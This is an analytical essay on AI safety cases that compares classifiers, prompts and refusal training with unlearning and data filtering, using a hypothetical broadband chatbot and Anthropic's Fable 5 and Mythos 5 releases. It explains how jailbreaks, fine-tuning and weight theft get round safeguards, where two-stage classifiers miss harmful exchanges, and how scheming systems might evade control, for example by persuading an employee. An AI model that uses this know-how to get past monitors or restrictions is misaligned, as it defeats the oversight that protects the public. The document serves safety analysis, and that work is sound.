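# Interface Restriction and Capability Removal in Safety Arguments for Deployed AI

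## The difference between what a model does and what it can do

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make a system safer by limiting it in two broad ways. An interface restriction limits what users can get from a model but leaves its underlying abilities in place. Capability removal changes the model itself so that it cannot do the dangerous thing through any interface. A company that says its chatbot "cannot" help anyone break into a computer may mean either one, and it seldom says which. The difference matters when a developer makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. The two methods support different kinds of safety case because an interface restriction may apply only on one company's website, while capability removal applies wherever the model is used.

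For example, a broadband company rents a general-purpose model to run a website assistant that answers questions about bills and faulty routers. The model can also write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended, but no customer has ever seen the model write one.

### From the weights to the chat window

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. A small program picks one token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. What the function computes depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has many billions of them. In the first and longest stage of training, a computer repeatedly adjusts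 the weights so that the function gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, then turns the result into an assistant. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

AI developers don't specify a model's abilities in advance; they find out what it can do after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose engineers work to a specification. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did not explicitly train its model Mythos Preview to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. In one test on roughly 7,000 entry points into software repositories, two other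 Anthropic models each caused a single crash at the third of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. A broadband company that rents a model like this to answer customers' questions about routers also gets its ability to write exploits.

Several layers sit between the model's weights and the customer. The customer logs in to an account and types a question into the chat window. A classifier, which is a separate model, checks the question and may block it or send it elsewhere. The company's software then adds a system prompt before the question. This is a standing text that sets out the assistant's role and the subjects it should keep to. While composing an answer, the model may call tools, such as a program that looks up the customer's last bill. Another classifier may check the answer before it reaches the screen.

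The boundary between a model and its surroundings is largely a matter of convention. On a strict convention, the model is the function and its weights, and everything else is a background condition that a tester can vary. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) instead considers the whole AI system, including its prompts and any databases it uses. There is a good reason for this, because the layers around a model can add abilities as well as restrict them. For example, a model with no skill at attacking computers may gain some for the length of a conversation if its system prompt contains the manual for a piece of attack software.

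### Seven places to put a limit

Developers can limit a model at each layer of the deployed system and also through training. The common limits, ordered from the farthest from the weights to the deepest in them, are access rules, tool permissions, classifiers, instructions in the prompt, refusal training, unlearning, and never having learned the capability.

Access rules change only who may use the system, so anyone who gets past the login can use everything the assistant can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes one such rule. Mythos 5, which lacks certain safeguards, is available only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

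Tool permissions determine what the model's output can cause. Sharkey and colleagues call the resources and opportunities open to a system its affordances, and point out that a system able to browse the web cannot do so without an internet connection. When a task requires an affordance, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends narrowing the permissions that come with it. The broadband assistant might be allowed to read one customer's bill but not to change it or open anyone else's. These restrictions don't affect what the model can do in words. An assistant that cannot run code can still write an exploit, which a person can copy and run. Affordances also tend to lead to further affordances. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can get the answer if it has a web browser, because it can find a calculator.

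A classifier changes which answers reach the user without changing the model's weights. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic offers it to the general public because classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. When a classifier triggers in the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified of the switch. In tests, Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because of its classifiers. The classifiers also block some harmless requests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cyber subjects, knowing that this would continue.

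An instruction in the prompt, such as "discuss only broadband", works differently because it acts only through the model's own processing of the text. It changes the input but leaves the weights and every skill they support unchanged, so deleting the instruction removes the restriction.

Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests, so the limit is in the weights and goes wherever they are copied, unlike a classifier. Unlearning also trains a finished model further, but it aims to erase the chosen knowledge or skill itself. If it works, the model loses the ability to write exploits, whatever the user or prompt, and stays patient with billing questions. The limit is deepest when the model never learned the skill because the developer left the relevant material out of the training data. Clever prompting then has nothing to bring out, although new training or a manual pasted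 into the prompt could still supply what is missing. The history of Mythos Preview suggests that exploits would be hard to prevent this way, because the skill grows out of general coding ability and not out of a separate body of material that a developer could leave out.

Safety engineers in older industries design a hazard out where possible and put guards around it only where they cannot. By that rule, unlearning and data filtering would come before any classifier. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI developers instead combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

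Access rules, tool permissions, classifiers and prompts are interface restrictions. Unlearning and data filtering are attempts at capability removal. Refusal training is harder to categorize, and doing so requires a more precise definition of capability.

### What it is to have a capability

If a user asks the broadband assistant for an exploit, it will probably decline. A tester who concludes from this that the model cannot write one has confused performance with competence. Similarly, an expert who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in bad light, but still has the expertise.

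*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. A program that prints random tokens would eventually print a working exploit, but this would not show that it had the capability to write one. The condition about trying excludes successes that are accidental in a different way. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model can give the correct answer without doing any addition.

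In full, the definition says that a model M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions B (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of picking tokens) such that the following holds reliably across many instances of X:

*if M's output under B is best explained as directed at X, then M succeeds at X.*

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a much weaker sense that doesn't imply a mind, and they offer a behavioural test for it. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters a part of the request that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters a part that doesn't. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer to 58, while rewording the question should leave the answer the same. With exploits, a tester could alter the flaw in the target program. A model that was only reciting an exploit from its training data would still produce the old one.

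A tester who follows the definition discards every output that is not an attempt and counts successes among the rest. A thousand refusals from the broadband assistant contain no attempts, so they are no evidence that the underlying model lacks the skill. The tester must also vary the background conditions. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model can write exploits, but to show that it cannot, the tester has to rule out success under every set, including those nobody has thought of. Elicitation is the search for the conditions that bring out a model's best performance, by prompting, tools or further training, and the strength of a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how thorough that search was.

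The definition has weaknesses. The behavioural test fails for tasks such as translation, where nearly any change to the request matters, and behaviour alone may not be enough to determine what best explains an output. "Reliably" is also ambiguous when the skill is dangerous. A model that produced a working exploit once in five hundred attempts would be useless to most employers, but an attacker may need only one exploit. The definition also doesn't cover what a person can do with the model's help. An inexperienced programmer might build malicious software with help from a model that could not have built it alone.

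### Why refusal training is a hard case

Refusal training alters a model's weights, but it does not necessarily remove a capability. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer fine-tunes the first model towards higher scores. Polite refusals of dangerous requests score well, so the model learns to produce them.

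Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that the underlying skill survives. The procedure changes the weights very little compared with the original training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the model's earlier outputs. Later fine-tuning easily undoes the refusals, even when nobody intends it to, and so do some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. On this view, "if the model tries, it succeeds" is as true as it was before, but the model tries less often. Sharkey and colleagues put the point in terms of propensities, a system's tendencies to do one thing over another. They cite GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that ordinarily refused politely to produce certain content but could produce it when jailbroken.

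Refusal training therefore fits the definition of an interface restriction, even though it changes the model's weights, because it limits what users get and leaves the ability in place.

That verdict depends on the training being imperfect. A model might never attempt an exploit under any prompt, yet it could still be true that it would succeed if it tried. It seems perverse to insist that such a model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin admit that this case, which they treat as hypothetical, is a problem for their definition. They consider also requiring that some course of action that would produce an exploit be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the probability that the model produces the corresponding text. If that is right, suppression gradually becomes removal as the probability falls towards zero under every prompt. A developer who wanted to claim removal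 on the basis of refusal training would have to show that the probability falls that far, not just that the model usually declines.

### A fragile glass in a box of foam

Philosophers met the same difficulty earlier, when they tried to define fragility. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A glass packed in foam would not break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces the example to Johnston and Bird. In Johnston's term, the foam masks the disposition to break, because it interrupts the process that leads from blow to breakage without changing the glass. Other kinds of interference remove the disposition at the critical moment. For example, if a device cuts off the current in an electrical wire whenever anything is about to touch it, the wire does stop being live.

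If a classifier stopped every exploit a model wrote from reaching the customer, the assistant as a whole could no longer deliver exploits, but the model would be as able to write them as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a similar case, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she can't use her skill in her present situation.

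Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. The usual reply is to imagine an exact duplicate of the glass standing on a bare table. The duplicate is certainly fragile, and if fragility depends only on how a thing is made, the packed glass must be fragile too. AI models provide a real example of such duplicates, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but one is deployed with restrictions and the other largely without them. The dispute matters less for safety than for metaphysics because both sides agree that the glass would break if struck without the packing. Choi and Gundersen's wording even has an advantage, since it requires the speaker to mention the packing.

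### Three senses of "cannot"

When a company says "our assistant cannot write exploits," it may mean that no customer can get one through the chat interface as the company now runs it. Testers can check this by attacking the deployed system. The claim does not cover the capabilities in the model's weights, and it no longer applies once the company removes a classifier, connects a new tool or moves the model to another product.

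A stronger claim is that the model cannot write exploits *without further training*, meaning that no prompt, tool or setting would get it to produce one with its current weights. The claim has to cover tools and documents because a manual in the prompt can supply knowledge the weights lack. A model that refuses to write exploits but can be jailbroken into doing so does not meet this standard. If unlearning left no prompt able to elicit the skill, the model would meet the standard, even if a day of fine-tuning restored the skill.

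The strongest claim is that nobody with realistic resources could get exploits from the model, even if they had the weights and trained them further. The claim needs the limit on resources because fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old weights, so someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model a great deal that it never knew. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit. If the model writes exploits fluently after a little fine-tuning, it very likely had the skill already. At the other extreme, restoring the skill takes as much computing power as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it, so having these weights gives an attacker no head start.

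Safety arguments rely on different senses of the claim that a model cannot do something. An inability argument, in the terminology of *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), needs the strongest sense, while a control argument can rely on the weakest as long as the restrictions hold. Anyone who makes the strongest claim should also state how much it would cost to get the capability from the model and which adversary they have in mind, because a cost that would stop a lone criminal may be trivial to a government.

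## Which safety arguments depend on which kind of limit

A developer whose safety case claims that "our assistant cannot write exploits" must choose an argument to support that claim. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a robber who does not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't yet walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be free and able to steal but not do so (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). In the AI version of deference, the assurance comes from another AI system whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's. Someone must first show that this second system is honest, which usually takes a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds in that order as systems become more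 capable.

### The premises side by side

These arguments rely on a red team, a group that plays the attacker. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help bring down a power grid, so the red team sets proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that any model able to help with the real attack could also do. The deployment window is the period the safety case is supposed to cover.

| | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness |
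|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | The system could not cause the harm while the restrictions are in force | The system would not cause the harm although it could |
| Weights | Anyone may have them | The developer keeps them secure | The developer keeps them secure |
| Restrictions | None | In force throughout | None needed for the claim |
| What the tests must show | The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning would have brought the ability out | Users and system fail to get round the restrictions, even when they pursue their best strategy | The system behaves as intended in a wide variety of situations, wherever testers can judge its behaviour reliably |
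| Over the deployment window | The system stays incapable as it learns and as people modify it | Nobody finds a way round the restrictions | The good behaviour carries over to situations unlike the tests |
| The red team | Nearly as good as real attackers at finding strategies | Nearly as good as real attackers at finding ways round | Searches hard for lapses |

Control and trustworthiness arguments rely on the premise that the model's weights stay secure, but an inability argument cannot. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its classifier, so a control argument that ignores theft is incomplete, however well the classifier works. A trustworthiness argument that ignores theft is also incomplete, because a thief can retrain a model that reliably refuses so that it complies. An inability argument has to hold even for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its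 claim covers every realistic setting, including a stranger's own computer.

Clymer and colleagues explain a security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2023 by saying that a system is probably safe if either it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or its weights are secure and its actions on the server are well monitored. A developer therefore needs to establish both the security and the monitoring only if it can't establish the inability.

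Control arguments need secure weights for another reason too. Many restrictions work by giving the developer a chance to react. Suppose that a developer shuts its systems down the first time it catches an attempt to cause a catastrophe. Let each attempt succeed with probability *s*, get caught with probability *c*, and otherwise fail unnoticed. If the attempts are independent and continue until one of them succeeds or gets caught, the probability that success comes first is

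*s / (s + c)*.

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and monitoring catches nine in a hundred, the attacker has a 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%, chance of succeeding before being caught. Clymer and colleagues use this formula for AI systems acting on their own, but it also roughly fits a user whom the company bans at the first detection. They warn that real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who fails unnoticed may learn how the monitoring works. A stolen copy has no monitoring, so a persistent attacker eventually succeeds with probability 1.

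Some interface restrictions support control arguments, and others support trustworthiness arguments. Access rules, tool permissions and classifiers are control measures. Refusal training supports a trustworthiness argument because it concerns what a model does when it could do otherwise. An instruction in the system prompt also supports a trustworthiness argument, since it helps only if the model follows it. Even a control argument may contain a trustworthiness argument, because somebody has to show that the classifier watching the model is reliable. All of these restrictions leave the model's abilities in the weights. The safety argument for a release such as Fable 5, which relies on classifiers, therefore cannot rest on inability in the subjects those classifiers cover.

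Some inability arguments also need secure weights, so the contrast is less clean than it appears in the table. A model that fails every proxy task today may pass next year, once someone has invented better software to put around it. A developer can allow for this with a margin of safety, by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would easily have met this standard. Alternatively, the developer can track such improvements after release and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, which is possible only if the developer still controls every copy.

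Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) use "inability" in a weaker sense in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a paper on systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They allow an inability argument to cover a single deployment setting. Their example is a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that works only as a classifier and has no space to write out its reasoning. The model can't use its persuasiveness in that setting, but this is a control argument by the definitions of Clymer and colleagues, because somebody could give the model a different task.

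### Why unlearning counts as control

Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning and data filtering as control arguments, though one might expect to find them under inability. In their version, the developer tries to erase certain facts, such as those needed to make a biological weapon, and then keeps checking whether the system has relearned them. If it has, the developer resets the system's memory or erases the facts again. Only someone who holds the weights can keep doing this, so the argument as they describe it does belong under control.

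They rate the approach's maximum strength as weak to moderate. On their scale, a weak argument provides only supplementary evidence, while a moderate one can bring the risk down to an acceptable level in combination with others. They give this rating because many ways around a developer's restrictions don't depend on particular facts. For example, a system might persuade an employee to help it, and erasing the skill of persuasion might be impossible without damaging general reasoning. They rate the approach as strong, however, in its ability to keep working as systems improve. However capable a system is, it may be unable to attack some servers without knowing something about their operating system.

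The premises for inability suggest that arguments based on capability removal often belong under control. Inability requires that a system fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and a model that recovers an erased skill after a little fine-tuning doesn't meet that condition. Such a model doesn't fit control exactly either, because it lacks the skill for now, like a robber who has forgotten the combination of a safe but could be told it again.

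This classification goes by method, but the premises for inability concern only the result. If a developer erases a skill and the model still fails after lengthy fine-tuning on good demonstrations, it meets the same condition as a model that was always too weak, and should be classified the same way. The case for reclassifying data filtering is even stronger, because a model that never learned something has no hidden remnant of it to recover. It would be better to treat removal as a control measure until it has withstood serious fine-tuning, and after that as inability against any adversary who can't do more fine-tuning than the testers did.

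The appropriate strength rating also depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues justify their rating by the many ways an AI system might evade control, most of which require general skills. The rating may be too low for some misuse by people, which depends much more on scarce facts. It seems about right or even too high for exploits, which depend on general coding ability.

### A cyber inability argument from top to bottom

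*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyberattacks. It uses a standard notation to break each claim into more specific ones until evidence can support them directly. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite its evidence.

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable", because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and a figure would give a false impression of rigour. They then split the claim into one part for conventional attacks and another for attacks unlike any seen before.

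For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, the system helps a person without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as helping if it lets that person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of expertise. The developer has to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

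For the proxy tasks, Goemans and colleagues suggest two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To set the pass marks, the developer should know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Testers then run the AI system on the challenges, alone or with human guidance, or see how people perform with its help. The lowest level of the argument consists of the scores and evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the AI system's best performance.

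The argument then goes from the test result back to the overall safety claim: the system scored below the pass mark, so it can't do for a non-expert what an apprentice's training would, so it can't do anything harder, so conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk. Each step depends on a supporting claim that can fail. The list of risk models may be incomplete because governments keep some methods of attack secret. A company in a hurry to release may choose tasks that its system happens to do badly. A hostile state with a private database of software flaws may get more out of fine-tuning than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative pass marks as a partial remedy for this last problem.

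No developer could complete this argument for Mythos Preview, given the model's skill at exploits. The argument suits weaker models, or a model from which the developer has removed that skill.

Novel attacks need different treatment because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the developer offers evidence that it monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, that companies have strong incentives not to shut down a product, and that nobody can effectively take an open-weight model offline. Half of this inability argument therefore depends on the developer keeping control of the weights.

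Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this part of the template from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They point out that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. That argument would be hard to supply, because an emergency plan is evidence that the developer would respond to a novel attack, but not that the system couldn't carry one out.

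Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases for AI justify a system after it is built. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. Data filtering is such a decision, and they mention changes to a model's initial training as a way to limit dangerous capabilities. In the template of Goemans and colleagues, filtering would matter only through its effect on test scores.

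The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short companion to the template it helped write, explains when an inability argument weakens. The Institute considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because small doubts then begin to matter. The tests may not capture the system's real capability, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the system may be deliberately underperforming. More capable systems will need arguments about safeguards, though the Institute expects these still to rely on some claims about inability. For example, safeguards against human misuse are not enough if the system can intentionally cause harm by itself.

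*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that inability is unlikely to remain the main safety argument in the long run, because systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Capability removal is a possible exception, since it might leave a very capable system unable to do one particular thing. The Institute's warning would still apply, because a developer who trains a skill away until the score falls just below the threshold has almost no margin of safety.

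### Refusal and incapacity under one label

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 earlier studies, proposed a different division. They split what they call capability-oriented arguments into control arguments and intrinsic arguments. Their control argument, which is close to that of Clymer and colleagues, is that the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent it, nobody will modify the system to lift them, and nobody will steal the weights.

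Their example of an intrinsic argument claims both that the system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, and that safety training makes it refuse forbidden requests "across tested scenarios". The first is the strongest form of inability claim. The second is a modest trustworthiness claim, because it covers only the tested scenarios. It does not support the first, since a refusal makes a difference only when the system could have done what was asked.

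Lee and colleagues sort refusals by origin. An argument counts as control if a filter outside the model produces the refusal, and as intrinsic if training has built the refusal into the model. This makes some sense because a trained refusal travels with the weights, but someone who has a copy can undo it by fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also say that their categories overlap by design. That is reasonable for a catalogue of arguments, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether an "intrinsic" safety case would still hold after the weights are published. The reviewer would have to judge the example's two claims separately.

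### Where each limit acts on the risk

A little probability makes it easier to see what each limit contributes. Balesni and colleagues break down the risk from a scheming system into the probability that it can scheme, times the probability that it will if it can, times the probability that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. A similar breakdown works for a person who misuses a model during some fixed period:

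*P(harm) = P(capability present) × P(reached, given present) × P(used, given reached).*

"Present" means some copy of the model has the capability at some time in the period. "Reached" means someone with bad intentions gets the model to exercise it, and "used" means this person goes on to cause the harm. The probabilities multiply in this way because each step requires the one before it.

There are four main routes to a capability that is present, and they give an upper limit on the middle factor:

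*P(reached, given present) ≤ P(jailbreak) + P(theft) + P(redeployment) + P(fine-tuning access).*

Each term is the probability that somebody reaches the capability by that route, given that it is present. The sum is an upper limit because two routes may succeed in the same period, and adding the probabilities then counts that case twice. The inequality holds whether or not the routes are independent, as long as the list is complete. Clymer and colleagues give an exact rule for two events,

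*P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]*,

but to use it a developer has to know how the routes depend on one another. In a safety case it is usually better to overstate the risk than to guess at that.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the probability that a model can write exploits is 0.90. If it can, the probability that someone reaches this skill within a year is 0.20 by jailbreak, 0.02 by theft, 0.05 by redeployment and 0.03 by fine-tuning access, for a total of 0.30. (If the routes were independent, the exact figure would be about 0.28.) Someone who reaches the skill causes serious harm with probability 0.01. The first line of the table multiplies 0.90, 0.30 and 0.01, and the other lines change one thing at a time.

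| Invented case | Present | Reached, given present | Used, given reached | Risk of harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held, ordinary classifier | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27% |
| Weights held, jailbreaks ten times rarer | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11% |
| Weights published, nothing removed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.90% |
| Weights held, skill removed | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.09% |
| Weights published, skill removed | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.55% |

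A classifier that makes jailbreaks ten times rarer lowers the total risk only by a factor of 2.5, because it doesn't affect the other routes. Even a perfect classifier would leave a risk of 0.09%. Refusal training also mainly lowers the jailbreak term. Computer security lowers the theft term, and contracts with business customers can lower the terms for redeployment and fine-tuning. Tool permissions mostly lower the last factor, because a person who has obtained an exploit as text must still run it somewhere. Access rules can lower several terms at once by reducing the number of people who might try and excluding some who would do harm. Once the developer publishes the weights, the middle factor becomes 1 and the classifier no longer reduces the risk.

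Capability removal lowers the first factor, but it can fail in its own ways. The removal may be incomplete, so that some prompt still brings out the skill. The model may relearn the skill through fine-tuning. Or somebody may supply the missing knowledge through the prompt or a search engine. In the fourth line of the table, these failures have probabilities of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. We assume for simplicity that no two happen together, so the first factor is their sum, 0.16.

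However, the middle factor has risen from 0.30 to 0.56. If the removal was incomplete, an attacker still has to reach the skill by one of the four routes, which happens with probability 0.30. But a person who has retrained the model or resupplied the knowledge can already use the skill. The probability that the skill is both present and reached is therefore 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.09, and dividing this by 0.16, the probability that the skill is present, gives 0.56. Removal made the skill more than five times less likely to be present, but the risk fell only by a factor of three. A developer who lowered the first factor but left the middle one at 0.30 would overstate the benefit of removal.

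In the last line, publication lets many more people try to retrain the model. The probability of relearning rises to 0.40 and that of resupply to 0.05. Combined with the probability of incomplete removal, these give 0.55. Unlike the classifier, removal still helps after publication, but how much depends almost entirely on how hard the skill is to restore. Both published cases probably look too safe, because the last factor stays at 0.01 even though more people would have the model.

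Nobody has real numbers of this kind. Balesni and colleagues say that current methods would very likely produce badly calibrated ones, and they recommend their breakdown only for organising the reasoning. It is useful for that. For example, ten thousand failed jailbreaks are evidence about one term of the middle factor but have no bearing on theft.

### A claim with its conditions attached

A developer who relies on interface restrictions can still make an honest claim, provided that it states the conditions. Buhl and colleagues recommend that every safety case describe the system and its intended deployment, list the changes that would require a new case, and give any time limit and assumptions. For the broadband assistant, the claim might read:

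*Through the company's chat window, as configured on 1 December, a customer with an ordinary account and up to forty hours to spend cannot obtain a working exploit for fully patched software. This holds for six months, provided that the developer keeps the weights secure and that no customer can fine-tune the model.*

Mentioning the chat window excludes other products built on the same model, and including the date excludes later changes to its tools or filters. Lee and colleagues give a similarly restricted example, the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. This claim specifies the interface and the people but leaves out effort, time and the weights.

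The limit on effort is needed because, as Clymer and colleagues note, testers may put less work into finding jailbreaks than all the users of a deployed system combined. If the red team spent forty hours, the developer has no evidence about an attacker who spends four thousand. The "ordinary account" condition matters for a similar reason, since an employee of the broadband company may be able to switch the classifier off.

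The time limit accounts for improvements in methods of attack. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original computing power. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. A new jailbreak could also trigger an update before the time limit. Someone therefore has to keep watching for these changes, but in the review by Lee and colleagues, no more than about a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring and action after release.

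The assumption that the weights will not leak concerns people and computer security, so no test of the model can support it. Clymer and colleagues suggest checking it by having outside auditors attack the developer's security. If the weights leak anyway, the safety claim remains true of the chat window as long as the filters hold, but it does not cover the leaked copies.

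## Filters around a capable model, and what jailbreaks do to them

A safety claim about a chat window depends on the filter behind it, so a reviewer needs to know how such filters work and how much effort it takes to bypass them.

### How a classifier handles a request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the design on which Anthropic later based Fable 5's filters. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is permissible, uses it to generate large numbers of example requests and answers, and trains the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain. The original system had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. The second ran while the model was writing, so it could stop an answer partway through.

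An answer may look harmless until it is read with the question that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads each answer together with the whole conversation. Because this takes a lot of computing power, a screen that needs less computing checks all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

A cheap way to screen text is to use numbers that the model has already computed. While it processes a message, a language model produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

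*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.*

Here the *a*'s are activations, and training on harmful and harmless examples sets the *w*'s and *b*. The probe flags the exchange if the score passes a threshold.

If the screen uses *c₁* units of compute per exchange, the full classifier uses *c₂*, and the screen escalates a fraction *f* of the traffic, the average compute per exchange is *c₁ + f·c₂*. With invented values of 1 for *c₁* and 100 for *c₂*, and an escalation rate of 2%, the average is 3 instead of 100. Perez and Sharma report a 40-fold reduction in compute for their whole system. However, harmful exchanges that the screen misses never reach the full classifier. If the screen flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the classifier confirms 95% of those, together they catch only about 94%. The developer therefore has to set the screen to err toward flagging.

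Fable 5's filter for cyberattacks has these two stages. Suppose the broadband company runs its assistant on Fable 5, and a customer asks for an exploit against a neighbour's router. As the model processes the message, a probe scores its activations. A question about a bill would get a low score, and the answer would go out as usual. The request for an exploit should get a high score, which triggers a second language model to read the conversation. The system combines this model's verdict with the probe's to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful cyber conversations and on attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

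What happens after a filter blocks a request depends on the product. Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to Opus 4.8, but the broadband company uses Anthropic's programming interface, where by default no model answers. The company's software receives a refusal with a category attached, and the company can choose whether to send the request to a weaker model.

### One model with several levels of access

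Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In April it had given an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it judged that they could.

At launch, Fable 5's new classifiers covered three areas. The cybersecurity classifier covered exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. The biology and chemistry classifier covered most requests on those subjects, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. The third area was distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to give it some of Claude's abilities.

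Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. They still triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Other users get the same model with some filters off. At launch, all the vetted partners with access to Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards, belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version with the cyber safeguards on but the biology and chemistry safeguards off. It directed other customers to Opus 4.8, through a verification programme, for security work that could serve attack or defence. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

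*Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal about the launch of Fable 5, describes an interface restriction, although its headline suggests that Anthropic removed the capabilities. The article reports that guardrails will block Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks, and that Anthropic is releasing the same model without some of those safeguards to about 200 organisations.

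The difference became visible in August, when Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, made new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users could get much more help with laboratory results and clinical questions, although the model's knowledge of biology had not changed.

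### Two arguments behind the fallback

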